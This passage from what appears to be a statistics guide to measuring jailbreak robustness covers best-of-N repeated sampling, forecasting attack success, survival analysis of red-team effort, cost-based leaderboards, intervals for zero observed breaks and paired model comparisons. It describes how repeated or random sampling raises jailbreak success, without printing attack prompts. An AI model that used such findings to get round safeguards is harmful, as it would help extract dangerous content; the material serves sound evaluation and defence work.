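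Chouldechova's team then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 prompts, taking 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose as the settings made the responses more random. Randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average therefore hardly changed, while more prompts could succeed over repeated attempts.

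They also sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The study that the prompts came from had reported a 31% success rate for one attempt without a jailbreak. Its best jailbreak scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges differed, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it beats repeating the unmodified prompt. The 83% is a poor estimate of what share of harmful requests Llama 2 will answer, because many of the 160 prompts were not clearly harmful.

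### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

Making 1,000 attempts at every prompt is expensive. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER to forecast the result from 100 or fewer attempts per prompt.

The tester starts by making *n* attempts at each prompt and counting the breaks. SABER then assumes that the prompts' true break rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set the shape, and a small *a* piles many prompts up near zero. The probability of *k* breaks in *n* attempts at a randomly chosen prompt is

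P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × B(*k* + *a*, *n* − *k* + *b*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where B is a standard function called the beta function. A computer finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed counts most probable. This treats a prompt with no breaks in 100 attempts as one whose rate is probably low, and not as one that can never break.

The next step is to average (1 − *p*)^*N* over the fitted distribution, which gives the share of prompts that survive *N* attempts:

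1 − ASR@N = Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *N*) / [Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *N*)] ≈ *C* × *N*^(−*a*)

Here Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and *C* is the constant Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*). The approximation on the right is a power law because the prompts still unbroken after many attempts are mostly those with break rates below about 1/*N*, and under a Beta distribution the share of such prompts shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−*a*).

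The tester has already measured ASR@n, so there is no need to estimate *C*. Dividing the power law at *N* by the power law at *n* cancels it and leaves what Feng's team call the anchored formula:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*

Suppose 60% of prompts break within 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, (100/1,000)^0.4 is about 0.40, so about 40% of the prompts still unbroken after 100 attempts should remain unbroken. That is 16% of all prompts, so the forecast for ASR@1,000 is 84%. A smaller *a* means slower growth. With *a* = 0.2 the forecast would be 75%, and with *a* = 0.8 it would be 94%. With *a* = 0.4, reaching an ASR of 95% would take about 18,000 attempts per prompt.

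Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench prompts with three attacks, two models and two judges. The anchored formula's forecasts of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per prompt were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, which does not match its results table.) A simpler method, which takes each prompt's observed rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a prompt with no successes in the first 100 attempts will never have one. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, when it forecast 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

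The growth curves of two attacks can also cross. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other. A defender who ranked the two by one attempt per prompt would have prioritized the wrong attack.

SABER's forecasts assume that attempts are independent, which excludes an attacker who learns from each refusal. The fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and prompt set, so changing any of them requires a new fit. The judge also scores each attempt separately, so false positives accumulate along with real successes and raise the forecast.

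The Beta distribution also implies that every prompt will break eventually. If 20% of the prompts in the worked example could never break, ASR@1,000 could not exceed 80%, and the forecast of 84% would be too high. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which some prompts never break, but it is hard to tell from 100 attempts whether a prompt is unbreakable or just breaks very rarely.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench prompts on two small open-weight models and found that the exponent changes with the number of attempts. On one model, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli instead uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the break rate follows a bell curve and prompts with extremely low break rates are rarer than under a Beta distribution. When fitted to the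 first 100 attempts, the log-normal distribution was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 in predicting the share of prompts still unbroken after more attempts. SABER's Beta fit was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other.

If the exponent rises with *N*, a fixed power law will underestimate the attacker. SABER's results are mostly consistent with this, since nine of its twelve forecasts of ASR@1,000 were too low and two were too high. Biroli's absolute rates are unreliable, because human readers confirmed only 14% of the breaks that the main judge flagged on one model. But the Beta fit also did worse under stricter labels. SABER seems good enough to forecast success rates at ten times as many attempts as the tester made, but much less trustworthy at a hundred times.

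### Breaking once and breaking every time

An attacker who wants to reuse or sell a jailbreak needs it to work reliably. If a jailbreak prompt works with probability *q* on each use, the chance that it works at least once in *k* uses is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, and the chance that it works every time is *q*^*k*. A prompt with a *q* of 50% has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten uses, but a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. A prompt that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

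*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) measured how much this requirement lowers published success rates. The study ran four attacks on five open-weight models and counted a jailbreak as consistent only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts out of ten. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than when one harmful verdict was enough. The most successful attack fell from 96% to 80%, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

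The drop disappeared when the researchers switched off the randomness in the judge. It therefore came from the judge's inconsistent scoring of borderline cases, and is little evidence of whether the attacked models were consistent. With the judge at its most random, one attack's rate under the ten-out-of-ten rule was 32%, compared with 86% when the judge was deterministic. The test set had only ten prompts, so these percentages are rough.

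Switching off a judge's randomness makes it give the same verdict each time it grades the same response, but that verdict can still be wrong. To measure how reliably a jailbreak works, a developer should collect a new response from the model on each attempt and check the judge's verdicts against human labels. The report should also state its rule for success, because a jailbreak that works at least once in ten attempts poses a different threat from one that works all ten times.

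### Developers' figures by number of attempts

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's cards include tests of indirect prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these success rates for a single attempt in a test by the security company Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute:

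| Model | Success rate, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 18% |

The summary describes Mythos Preview's success rate after 100 attempts as still near zero. If each of the test's 19 scenarios had the same 0.1% chance of breaking on every attempt, the rate would have reached 9.5% by then, so the few breaks were probably concentrated in a small part of the test. If Opus 4.6's one-attempt rate were the same in every scenario, 86% of scenarios would break within ten attempts, which is the most that rate allows.

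Anthropic reports in its system card that the later Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. According to Digital Applied's (2026) reading of the card, adaptive attacks in coding tests had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

Fable 5's 0.41% could be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeed and all scenarios are equally weak, 200 independent attempts will break 56% of scenarios. The same calculation gives 99% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that broke at least once in 200 attempts, Fable 5 is far more robust than the 56% implies.

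### Effort until a break

If testers eventually break every model, they can compare models by the effort required but not by the success rate. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the AI Security Institute broke every system it tested. Over six months, however, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models, a 42-fold increase that a success rate of 100% at both dates would not have shown. Finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

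Effort is harder to measure when some campaigns end without a break. Data from these campaigns are censored, meaning the tester knows that a break would have taken longer than the time spent, but not how much longer. Leaving these campaigns out makes the model look weaker, because only the quick successes remain. Recording a break at the time limit has the same effect.

Suppose six experts each attack the new model for up to ten hours. Three of them break it, after two, five and eight hours. One leaves after four hours without a break, and the other two reach the ten-hour limit. A survival curve uses all six campaigns by asking, at the time of each break, what share of the campaigns still running survived it. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated probability that the model remains unbroken:

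| Hours | Campaigns still running | Breaks | Probability of remaining unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 62.5% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 62.5% × 2/3 = 42% |

This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early. The expert who left after four hours counts as not yet having broken the model at two hours, then drops out of the calculation. The estimated chance of a break within ten hours is 58%, and the median time to a break is eight hours. Averaging only the three successful campaigns would give five hours. The method assumes that experts' reasons for leaving are unrelated to how the attack is going. If they tend to give up when the model seems strong, the curve will make the model look weaker than it is.

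Biroli's main analysis kept prompts that never broke and treated them as censored. Dropping the prompts with too few breaks to fit individually would have roughly doubled the estimated typical break rate for Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6% to 13% per attempt.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply survival analysis to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Their automated attacker tried up to ten strategies for each harmful task, with up to ten turns of conversation per strategy, and stopped at the first success. They measure time in strategies, and define the discovery curve Dis(*s*) as the probability of a break by strategy *s*. To compress the curve into one number, they add up its values:

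Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

If 60% of tasks break on the first strategy for one model and no others ever do, its total is 6. If the same 60% break only on the tenth strategy for a second model, its total is 0.6. Both models have an ASR of 60%, but the second takes ten times as many strategies to break.

Talokar and colleagues also estimate the hazard, which is the probability that the next strategy succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. They use a regression to compare hazards for the same task under different conditions, such as the language of the attack. A hazard ratio of 2 for a language would mean that each new strategy is roughly twice as likely to succeed in that language as in English. They found that success did not consistently rise in languages with less training data, contrary to earlier studies of chatbots.

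A count of strategies doesn't show that some take more computation than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures effort by the number of arithmetic operations the attack performs. It plots the share of prompts broken against the average computation used per prompt, including computation used on prompts that never break. Readers can then compare models by the computation needed to break half of the prompts.

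### FAR.AI's cost-based leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject area. It covers five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

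The team assembled 1,500 candidate attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Running every candidate on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so they started with eight requests per area. A candidate that succeeded on at least four of an area's eight went on to 24 new requests, and one that succeeded on at least half of those went on to the area's full set of 72. The first screen loses few good attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% passes it 97% of the time.

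In July 2026, the results for four leading models were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert's candidates mostly exploited the same weak areas that the random search had found.

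The average cost is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker may need only one, and ten small variations on a single idea are not ten separate weaknesses. The team therefore also estimated the cost of a first jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

They increase the last number when the successful candidates resemble each other. The simulated attacker makes eight attempts with each candidate and continues to 103 only if at least half succeed. Distinguishing a success rate of 75% from one of 85% takes 103 attempts with the usual error limits. If one candidate in ten passes the eight-attempt screen, the attacker averages 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103.

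By this measure, a first jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. Neither range includes biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. For every combination of model and area without a jailbreak, the team reports a censored value, a cost above $14,200. When no candidate in a pool works, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to three successes per pool. At that rate, an attacker would expect to test about a third of the pool before finding one. The bound applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. It is the same for all four models, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one model.

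*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports a spread in cost of more than a hundredfold, but that figure depends on how cost is counted. The bound of $14,200 is about 70 to 140 times Grok 4.5's cost using the estimates for a first jailbreak, but only 15 to 20 times for an attacker who skips the screening. The order of the models stayed the same under all the settings the team tried. According to the announcement, the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

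Judge errors may matter more than Timm and colleagues acknowledge. On 600 human-labelled responses, their automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of real breaks. If those rates applied throughout, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to have a recorded success rate of 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of real breaks, so even an attack that always worked would have an average recorded rate of 67% and usually fall short of 75%. The miss rate can't be that high for every attack, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, where the team found no universal biology jailbreaks, their absence is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

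The team argues that these errors don't change how the models compare, and they probably can't explain a gap between 63 jailbreaks and none. But the judge's miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown, because the labelled sample of 200 responses from earlier versions contained no real jailbreaks. The leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which would be too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the two models that held up have not been tested against the attacks most likely to break them.

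## Intervals for a measured rate, including a rate of zero

When no attack in a pool worked, FAR.AI's team still allowed for an average of up to three successes per pool, because another pool of the same size might have contained a working attack. In the running example, another 520 prompts from the same source might have produced 2 or 7 breaks in the old model and 1 in the new one. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates compatible with the count.

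The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method. If many testers each drew a fresh set of prompts and used the same method, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. The developer's one interval, from the old model's 4 breaks, either contains the true rate or doesn't, and 95% is not the probability that it does. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often misread it as that probability. A Bayesian credible interval does give such a probability, but it requires a prior.

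### Three ways to calculate an interval

The textbook formula is

rate ± 1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate) / *n*]

The standard error is the square root of the variance. A bell curve has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate. For the old model's 4 breaks in 520, the standard error is 0.38 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.02% to 1.52%. For the new model, the observed rate is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Read literally, this interval means that the model never breaks, and the formula would give the same interval after only five prompts with no breaks.

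The formula fails because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. As *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) explains, the Wilson interval calculates it from each candidate rate instead. It keeps every *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 of *p*'s own standard errors. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends this interval for tests of AI agents and gives the solution, with *z* = 1.96:

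centre = (rate + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = [*z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*)] × √[rate × (1 − rate)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]

For 4 breaks in 520, the interval's centre is 1.13% and its half-width is 0.83 percentage points, so it runs from 0.30% to 1.96%. For no breaks in 520, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 0.73%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses the binomial formula directly instead of a bell-curve approximation. For 4 observed breaks, the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of 4 or more breaks is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of 4 or fewer is 2.5%.

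| Method | 4 breaks in 520 | 0 breaks in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.02% to 1.52% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.30% to 1.96% | 0% to 0.73% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.21% to 1.96% | 0% to 0.71% |

### Which intervals keep their promise

Bowyer and colleagues checked coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For every test, they calculated intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate. They ran the full simulation five times.

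At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times, also had less than 95% coverage. If a test records no successful attacks, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the textbook interval does. Wilson intervals and Bayesian credible intervals came close to 95% coverage at all four test sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, but accept that the textbook formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

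This comparison is somewhat generous to the Bayesian method, because the simulated rates came from the same even distribution that the method assumed as its prior. The team also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the textbook ones. A bigger problem for red-teaming is that only about 1% of evenly drawn rates are below 1%, which is where the rates in the running example lie. The binomial formula gives the exact coverage for a test of 520 prompts at such rates:

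| True break rate | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| 1% | 89% | 96% | 98% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, 59% of tests record no breaks, and each of those tests produces a textbook interval of zero width that excludes the true rate. Although 520 prompts is more than the "few hundred" in the paper's full title, it is too few for the textbook formula at this rate, because the expected number of breaks matters as well as the number of prompts. The Wilson interval's coverage also falls below 95% at 0.1%. Wilson is a sensible default for a chart of many models, but a regulator who wants at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate should ask for Clopper–Pearson and accept the wider intervals.

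### The upper bound after a clean test

With a clean result, the only open question is how high the true rate could be. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error on that side. The bound is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^520 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%

Kaur gives the same figure, about one break in 174 prompts. At any higher rate, a test with no breaks would happen less than 5% of the time.

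Taking logarithms of the first line gives 520 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medicine in 1983. Their main point, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), was that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read about a complication rate of zero, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. At 30 the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, compared with an exact limit of 9.5%, and at 520 it gives 0.58%. The sample sizes that Kaur calculated for limits of 1% and 0.1% also follow from the rule, since they are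 roughly 3/0.01 and 3/0.001.

The one-sided bound of 0.57% is lower than the two-sided 0.71% in the table above, although the data are the same. Testers should choose between them before the test. If they report a two-sided interval after any break but switch to the one-sided bound when there are no breaks, their intervals will miss the true rate slightly more than 5% of the time.

The bound also applies only to the whole set. If the 520 prompts cover ten kinds of harm with 52 prompts each, a measured rate of zero gives an upper bound of 0.57% for the average rate but 5.6% for any one kind of harm. A developer who wants to claim that a model is safe on biological weapons, for example, needs to use the 5.6% bound.

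Upper bounds are easy to mistake for estimates. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% bounds out of caution can lead to errors when those bounds are used in later predictions or decisions. For example, a model with no breaks in 100 prompts has a one-sided bound of 3.0%, while the old model, which broke four times in 520, has one of about 1.8%. Ranking by upper bound would favour the old model, mainly because its developer tested it more.

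### When prompts resemble each other

All of these calculations treat the 520 prompts as independent trials, but prompts that share a template aren't independent. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used a HarmBench collection of 1,212 jailbreak prompts, each wrapping one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 attack templates, for an average of about 13 prompts per template. A model that resists a template for one request will probably resist it for others, so 13 prompts that share a template provide less information than 13 unrelated ones.

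The intra-cluster correlation, *r*, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between groups: 0 if prompts from one template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. With *m* prompts per group,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) follows the survey statistician Leslie Kish in defining the design effect as the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the measured rate. Dividing the number of prompts by this factor gives the effective sample size.

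Suppose the 520 prompts came from 52 templates, with ten prompts each and *r* = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones, so an interval should be √1.9, or about 1.38, times as wide as one that assumes independence.

For a clean result, Kaur advises against putting 274 into the formula for the upper bound, which would raise it from 0.57% to 1.1%. The design effect describes variance, but the bound depends on the probability of seeing no breaks at all. A better method is to let each template have its own break rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, and calculate the chance that all 52 come out clean. With *r* = 0.1, that chance falls to 5% at an average break rate of 0.82%, so grouping raises the upper bound by less than the first method suggests. *r* cannot be estimated from a clean test, because there are no breaks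 to compare across templates. The developer has to take the value from an earlier model or state the one they assumed.

Several responses to one prompt also form a group, and their correlation can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, used the same 350 prompts across eight models and three settings. The correlation *r* was 0.171, so the 8,830 responses had an effective sample size of about 1,716, and the audit's original intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. It found a correlation of 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407. Neither study was a red-team test, and *r* may well differ for jailbreaks because it depends on the prompts and on what counts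 as a success. Testers should therefore measure it on their own data where they can.

Collecting more responses to the same prompts eventually stops helping. With *m* responses per prompt and a correlation of *r* between them, the effective number of responses per prompt is *m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*], which can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.258, that limit is about 3.9. Having one judge model grade the same item repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found, on one dataset, that ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

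The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses 24 basic prompts for each kind of harm and rewrites them with eleven attacks, which makes 264 attack prompts per kind of harm. For a system that resisted all 264, the upper bound would be 1.1% if the results were independent, but 11.7% if each basic prompt always gave the same result under every attack. The true figure lies between these, and readers can't work it out from the count of 264 alone.

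Clustered standard errors adjust the textbook formula for grouped questions but don't fix its other faults. Bowyer's team also simulated tests with grouped questions, and in small tests neither the ordinary intervals nor the clustered ones achieved their stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups did so at every test size. The correction is still worth making in larger tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library that automates the correction, cites earlier work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

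### The Claude 2 disclosure

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how much can depend on the unit counted as a trial. In July 2023, Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that the company had tried 328 harmful prompts and that the model had given a harmful response in four cases. Treating each prompt as one trial, Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

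The card also says that the testers took five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The four cases are prompts, so dividing 4 by 1,640 would mix prompts with responses. Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the rate per response, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. That rate is the one that matters for everyday use, since a user receives one response to each prompt.

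If a prompt counted as harmful when any of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses. The per-prompt rate would then be an ASR@5, which can't fairly be compared with the running example's one-response rates. If the testers instead scored each prompt on the average of its five responses, some of the other 324 prompts could also have produced harmful responses, and the rate could exceed 1.22%.

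According to the card, the model's safeguards failed in about half of the sampled responses in one of the four cases, far above the average across all prompts. Responses to the same prompt were therefore clearly correlated, and an interval that treated all 1,640 responses as independent would have been too narrow even if Anthropic had published the missing count.

### This list of prompts, or all prompts like them

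Even with the unit settled, a rate can describe either the prompts on the list or the larger population they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) formalises this distinction. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as AI 800-3, calls performance on the exact items in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential items similar to them "generalized accuracy". The same distinction applies to break rates.

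The rate for the wider population needs a wider interval because chance enters twice. The model might answer the same prompt differently next time, and a different draw would have produced different prompts. For *n* prompts with *m* responses each,

variance of the wider rate = (variance between prompts)/*n* + (variance within prompts)/(*n* × *m*)

For the rate on the fixed list, uncertainty comes only from the second term. Taking more responses per prompt shrinks that term towards zero, so a tester who takes enough of them can estimate this rate almost exactly. The first term shrinks only when the tester adds new prompts.

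Suppose the old model always breaks on the four prompts that broke it and never on the other 516. Repeating the test would give 4 breaks every time, so the rate on this list would be 0.77% with no uncertainty. The rate for similar prompts would still have an exact interval of 0.21% to 1.96%. If all 520 prompts were equally likely to break the model, both rates would be equally uncertain. According to NIST's summary of the report, the simple formula based on the spread of item scores is valid for generalized accuracy (the rate for similar prompts) but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy (the rate on the fixed list). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed list without differing significantly on the wider population.

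A developer who wants to know whether a patch worked on a known list of prompts can use the attack success rate on that list. A regulator nearly always cares about the rate across a wider range of prompts, since attackers won't confine themselves to the list.

Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, regressions that estimate a difficulty for each item and an ability for each system. On results from 22 leading models and three benchmarks, these often gave narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions. Those benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, where models get many items right and many wrong. If no model failed on any prompt in a jailbreak test, the regression could not distinguish difficult prompts from easy ones, and its intervals would depend mostly on its assumptions.

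### Attacks unlike those tested

An interval applies only to items similar to those tested, and retraining a model can change which attacks work. Chang and colleagues took 75 small models, built from 25 sets of training data with three separate training runs on each. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same safety examples in different orders. When two versions differed only in that order, the best of the 91 attack templates against one was also the best against the other in 67% of pairs. The figure fell to 27% when the two models came from separate initial training runs on the same data. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the study counted every failure to refuse as a success for the attacker. Still, an interval from one model is poor evidence about another that the same developer trained in the same way.

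A new kind of attack can also change the rate. The eight systems in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of harmful prompts sent without a jailbreak, and to 18.65% after the testers applied their attacks. Some kinds of harm that rarely produced unsafe responses without a jailbreak produced them more often under attack. The same judges scored both conditions, so the rise is more believable than either percentage. Testing more plain prompts would have narrowed the interval around the first rate without revealing the rate under attack. Similarly, the 18.65% doesn't reveal the rate under other conditions, because the benchmark uses known classes of attack in single messages and leaves out longer conversations and systems that use tools.

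Kaur states formally that a clean test limits the break rate only under the distribution of prompts that the tester drew from, unless there is some reason to think that another distribution is linked to it. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare with. If all 520 prompts in the running example were in English, the new model could break on every harmful prompt in Swahili, and the bound of 0.57% would still be correct for the prompts it describes.

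## Significance tests for comparing two systems

Each interval describes one model, but the developer in the running example also wants to know whether the new model is harder to break than the old one. The two models' exact intervals overlap, but this doesn't answer the question, because intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two models are equally easy to break. The developer calculates the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. They claim that the models differ only if the p-value is at or below a significance level chosen beforehand, usually 5%.

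A developer using this rule can make two kinds of error. A type I error, or false alarm, is announcing a difference between the models that doesn't exist. A type II error, or miss, is failing to announce a difference that does exist. The significance level limits how often false alarms happen. The test's power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a stated size.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

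The developer ran the same 520 prompts on both models, so each prompt gives a pair of results. In the example, 516 prompts broke neither model, four broke only the old one, and none broke only the new one or both. The McNemar test (1947) uses only the prompts on which the models differ, called discordant pairs. If the models are equally easy to break, each discordant prompt is as likely to have broken one as the other. The probability that all four broke the old model is then (1/2)^4, or 0.0625. A two-sided test also counts the probability that all four broke the new model, so the p-value is 0.125. This is above 0.05, so the developer can't announce an improvement.

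With *b* prompts that broke only the old model and *c* that broke only the new one, the general formula is

p-value = 2 × P(at most min(*b*, *c*) heads in *b* + *c* fair coin tosses)

with a maximum of 1. If *c* is zero, *b* has to be at least 6 for the p-value to fall below 0.05, since five discordant prompts give 0.0625 and six give 0.031. Once the old model had broken on only four prompts, no result from the new model could have been a significant improvement.

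That is the exact version of the test, and there are others. The asymptotic version uses a bell-curve approximation, with *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*). The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. They disagree about the running example:

| Version of the McNemar test | Two-sided p-value for 4 against 0 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.125 |
| Mid-p | 0.0625 |
| Asymptotic | 0.046 |

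Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test gives a false alarm at the 5% level, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test averaged 2.0%, so it is much stricter than necessary and misses more real differences. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The asymptotic version exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version and advise against the exact one.

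The developer could report an improvement here only by using the asymptotic version, which is hard to trust with so few discordant prompts. When there is no true difference between the systems, it gives a significant result in 12.5% of tests with exactly four discordant prompts. The test plan should specify which version to use, because a developer who chooses after seeing the results can pick the conclusion.

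### What an unpaired test loses

An unpaired test treats the two models' results as if they came from separate sets of prompts. This makes almost no difference in the running example, where Fisher's exact test, a standard unpaired test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.124. But no prompt in the example broke both models, and in practice models tend to share weaknesses.

Suppose an old model broke on 60 of 520 prompts and a new one on 48, with 46 prompts breaking both. Fourteen prompts broke only the old model and 2 broke only the new one, which gives an exact paired p-value of 0.004. An unpaired test compares only the totals, 60 and 48, and gives 0.22. It treats differences in prompt difficulty as noise, even though both models were given the same prompts. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document classification dataset, calls an unpaired test on shared items "both invalid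 and less powerful".

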